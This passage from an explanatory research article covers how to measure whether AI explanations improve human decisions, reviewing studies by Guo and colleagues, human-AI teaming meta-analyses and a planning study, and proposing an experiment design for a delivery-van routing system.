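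human-complementary value = R(inputs) − R(human decisions)

behavioural value = B(with explanation) − B(without explanation)

R is the average payoff of an ideal reasoner who knows all the probabilities and sees the information in the brackets. B is the average payoff people actually earn. The first value is the most anyone could gain from information about the particular case. The second excludes information that people's decisions already reflect. The third is the measured effect of the explanation.

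The earlier risk example shows how these values differ. With a benefit of 0.12, an ideal reasoner earns 0.02 on average if it doesn't know whether the risk is 0.05 or 0.15, and 0.035 if it does, so the theoretic value is 0.015. Suppose experienced operators can already tell a high risk from a low one 80% of the time. They earn 0.025 on average, which leaves a human-complementary value of 0.01. If an explanation raises their earnings to 0.031, its behavioural value is 0.006, or 60% of the human-complementary value.

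Guo and colleagues also use Blackwell's theorem to prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the system's prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reasoner who already has both, because such a reasoner could compute the explanation without help. Anyone who expects the explanation to help people is therefore assuming that those people don't make full use of the inputs.

This result has a condition that matters for the van, because the operator usually hasn't seen the traffic data behind the system's predictions. An explanation can therefore give even an ideal reasoner new information, but it can't be worth more than the data it came from. If knowing the data would hardly change anyone's choice, the task is a poor test of any explanation, and testers can check this before they recruit anyone.

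### When the payoffs are unknown

The three values depend on a payoff function, which a system with an unknown operator doesn't have. Guo and colleagues handle this by evaluating a whole class of decision problems. If there are two possible facts, such as "collision" and "no collision", it is enough to look at people who choose between two actions and switch at some probability μ. If one source of information is at least as useful as another at every μ, it is at least as useful for every decision about those facts. For a single source, Guo and colleagues define a robust value:

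robust value = the smallest value of R(inputs) − R(nothing), over all μ from 0 to 1

Taken literally, this minimum is always zero, because information can't help a person with μ = 0, who can take the same action whatever the probability and lose nothing. Testers therefore have to limit μ to thresholds that operators might plausibly have. In the risk example, exact figures are worth at least 0.01 to every operator whose benefit is between 0.07 and 0.13, but nothing to one whose benefit is 0.20. The comparison between two sources doesn't have this problem, because a tie at the extremes doesn't affect which source is better in between.

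### Results from three tasks

Guo and colleagues applied their method to two earlier experiments and a new one. In the first, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and in the second, whether reviews of books or beer were positive. The third was a model audit, in which judges decided whether a language model's training data contained toxic comments. The explanations listed one to five features from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into patterns that people can try to name.

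| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | Important words highlighted | +10 | 3 points either side |
| Hotel reviews | Two similar reviews | +8 | 4 to 11 |
| Hotel reviews | Random words highlighted | +7 | 3 to 10 |
| Book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 | all within −1 to 2 |
| Beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 | all within −3 to 1 |
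| Model audit | One feature | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| Model audit | Three features | +2 | 1 to 3 |
| Model audit | Five features | +4 | 3 to 5 |

People were poor at spotting fake hotel reviews without explanations. Their decisions captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value, so explanations had plenty of room to help. For book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's decisions already reflected. Guo and colleagues argue that their method would have predicted the disappointing result before anyone ran the study.

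Random highlighting helped nearly as much as highlighting the important words, and the intervals overlap. This result is the strongest reason to doubt that the explanation's content produced the gain. Perhaps any highlighting makes people read more carefully or changes how they use the system's prediction. Without the random condition, the researchers could have attributed the whole 10-point gain to the choice of words.

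In the model audit, a language model, Qwen3-14B, acted as the judge instead of people, and the same model had written the feature descriptions. Only the prompt that included features cast the model as a security analyst, so some of the gain may come from the wording. An ideal reasoner would have gained little from more than three features, but the simulated judge kept improving up to five. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge was not using all the available information. The result needs to be tested with people before anyone relies on it.

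All three tasks rewarded accuracy, so every judge had the same objective. The results therefore don't show whether one explanation can work for people with different objectives.

### Why explanations help in some studies and not in others

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. Guo and colleagues cite it as showing that explanations did not significantly improve decisions, but mistakenly describe the 370 effect sizes as "370 studies". People working with an AI system did better than people alone (a standardized difference of 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (−0.23). Whether the system gave explanations made no significant difference to either result. The comparison between systems with and without explanations is mostly between experiments that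 also differed in other ways, so it is weaker evidence than randomly giving explanations to only some participants.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the same data and found that only 10 of the 74 papers had conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. With explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to beat the better of the two alone (0.30, 95% interval −0.18 to 0.48). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two (−0.31, interval −0.48 to −0.11). None of the experiments varied feedback on purpose, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. The difference is still a good reason to tell a van operator how earlier trips turned out, so that they can learn when to trust the predictions.

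*Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (Zhou, Besch and colleagues, 2026) found a clear benefit from explanations. Fifty people who could see whole maps wrote 1,200 messages to help others find hidden treasure. A language model turned each message into guidance for a simulated traveller, and the researchers scored the message by how reliably and directly the traveller reached the treasure and how often it had to replan. They then gave 150 people messages with low, medium or high scores. These participants took paths about 7.7 steps shorter than those of 50 people who had no messages. Each higher level of message quality shortened the path by about another 3.7 steps.

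The simulated traveller was a useful filter, but its results sometimes differed from people's ratings. The researchers set cutoffs of 70% for success in the simulation and 70 for the helpfulness rating. Fifteen messages reached only the helpfulness cutoff, and 19 reached only the success cutoff. The 15 were on average more than twice as long as the 19 and more often gave exact numbers of steps. A tester who kept only the messages that reached the success cutoff would have discarded some that people found helpful.

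Guo and colleagues' theorem may explain part of the contrast with the meta-analysis. Someone judging a review has the whole text in front of them, so an explanation computed from it can only help them use information they already have. The treasure hunters could see only the area around them, so a message from someone with the map gave them new information. A van operator who can't see the traffic data is in a similar position. But the treasure hunters all had the same goal, so this study also doesn't show what happens when operators' objectives differ.

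### A study with assigned objectives

Researchers can test this directly by giving participants different objectives and the same explanation, although assigned objectives are artificial. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (2020) acknowledges that giving participants a utility score for each goal contradicts its assumption that such scores can't express people's preferences. But without the scores, online participants would have had no reason to care which goals a plan met, and the researchers could not have rewarded good choices. Assigned scores also give each choice a known value.

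Participants have to know how the researchers will judge their decisions. Otherwise, a poor score may only mean that they guessed wrong about what counts as success. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in the decisions people made with AI help. Only 10 had given participants enough information to work out the best decision in at least one condition.

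A study for the van could proceed as follows:

1. Choose scenarios in which the objectives favour different plans, and some in which they agree. Save the system's predictions.
2. Write a payment rule for each objective, with a price for every point of speed, safety and economy. Include the objectives that the counterexample search found and at least one hard limit.
3. Assign participants to objectives at random. Within each objective, randomly give some people the explanation, some a text of the same length with no relevant information, and some no text.
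4. Keep the explanation identical for every objective, and don't let whoever writes it see the assignments.
5. Check that participants understand their payment rule, and apply the same exclusion rules to every group.
6. Ask participants to choose a plan, then to predict its outcomes and those of the main alternative.
7. Tell half of the participants in each group how their choice turned out before the next scenario.

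Researchers who want a more realistic task can replace the price list with profiles. In *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026), participants read a traveller's profile and picked the plan that this person would choose. Some profiles contained a real trade-off and others a decoy. Plan B always broke the original request, so participants could not tell from its position which kind of profile they had. However, profiles make the best answer less certain, so the price list is better for a first study.

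The main measure is decision quality for each objective, in expected points under the participant's own payment rule. Researchers should calculate the points from the probabilities, not from what happened on one trip, because someone who sensibly chose the plan with the lower collision risk did not make a mistake if the van then had a collision.

An average over all operators can hide serious harm to some of them. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. One gives 60% of the weight to speed, another to economy and the third to safety, and each gives 20% to each of the other two criteria. Without an explanation, half of each group chooses A and half chooses B. After reading "A is faster and more economical than B", 90% choose A.

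| Main priority | Value of A minus B | Average change after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | +1.4 | +0.56 |
| Economy | +0.6 | +0.24 |
| Safety | −1.0 | −0.40 |

Participants gain 0.13 points on average, so the remark would look like a success if a study reported only the average. The second measure should therefore be the change for the worst-off group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in correct choices from 50% to 35%, with one choice per person, researchers need about 170 people in each of the two conditions for every objective, or roughly 1,000 people for three objectives. If one group seems to do badly, they should repeat the test on new participants, because the lowest of several averages is low partly by chance.

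The third measure is how accurately participants predict outcomes, such as A's collision risk. It helps distinguish understanding from obedience, since a participant can choose well just by following a recommendation. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) recommends using such measures rather than relying on participants' ratings alone. It also suggests recording how long people take, but warns that response times are very noisy.

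Researchers should decide before the study which results count as failure. Any of these should:

- A counterexample contradicts a claim that the explanation presents as true for everyone.
- Any objective group chooses worse with the explanation than without it, by more than a margin set in advance, even if the average improves.
- The uninformative text helps as much as the explanation.
- Participants choose better but predict outcomes no better than people without an explanation, when the purpose was to help them judge for themselves.
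- Groups with different objectives come away with different beliefs about the same risk, although they read the same words.

To claim that an explanation harmed no group, researchers need a confidence interval for every group that rules out a loss larger than the margin. A small difference between the groups with and without the explanation is not enough, because if the study was too small, the worst-off group may have lost several tenths of a point undetected. If the theoretic value was already close to zero, a null result shows only that the task gave the explanation nothing to improve.
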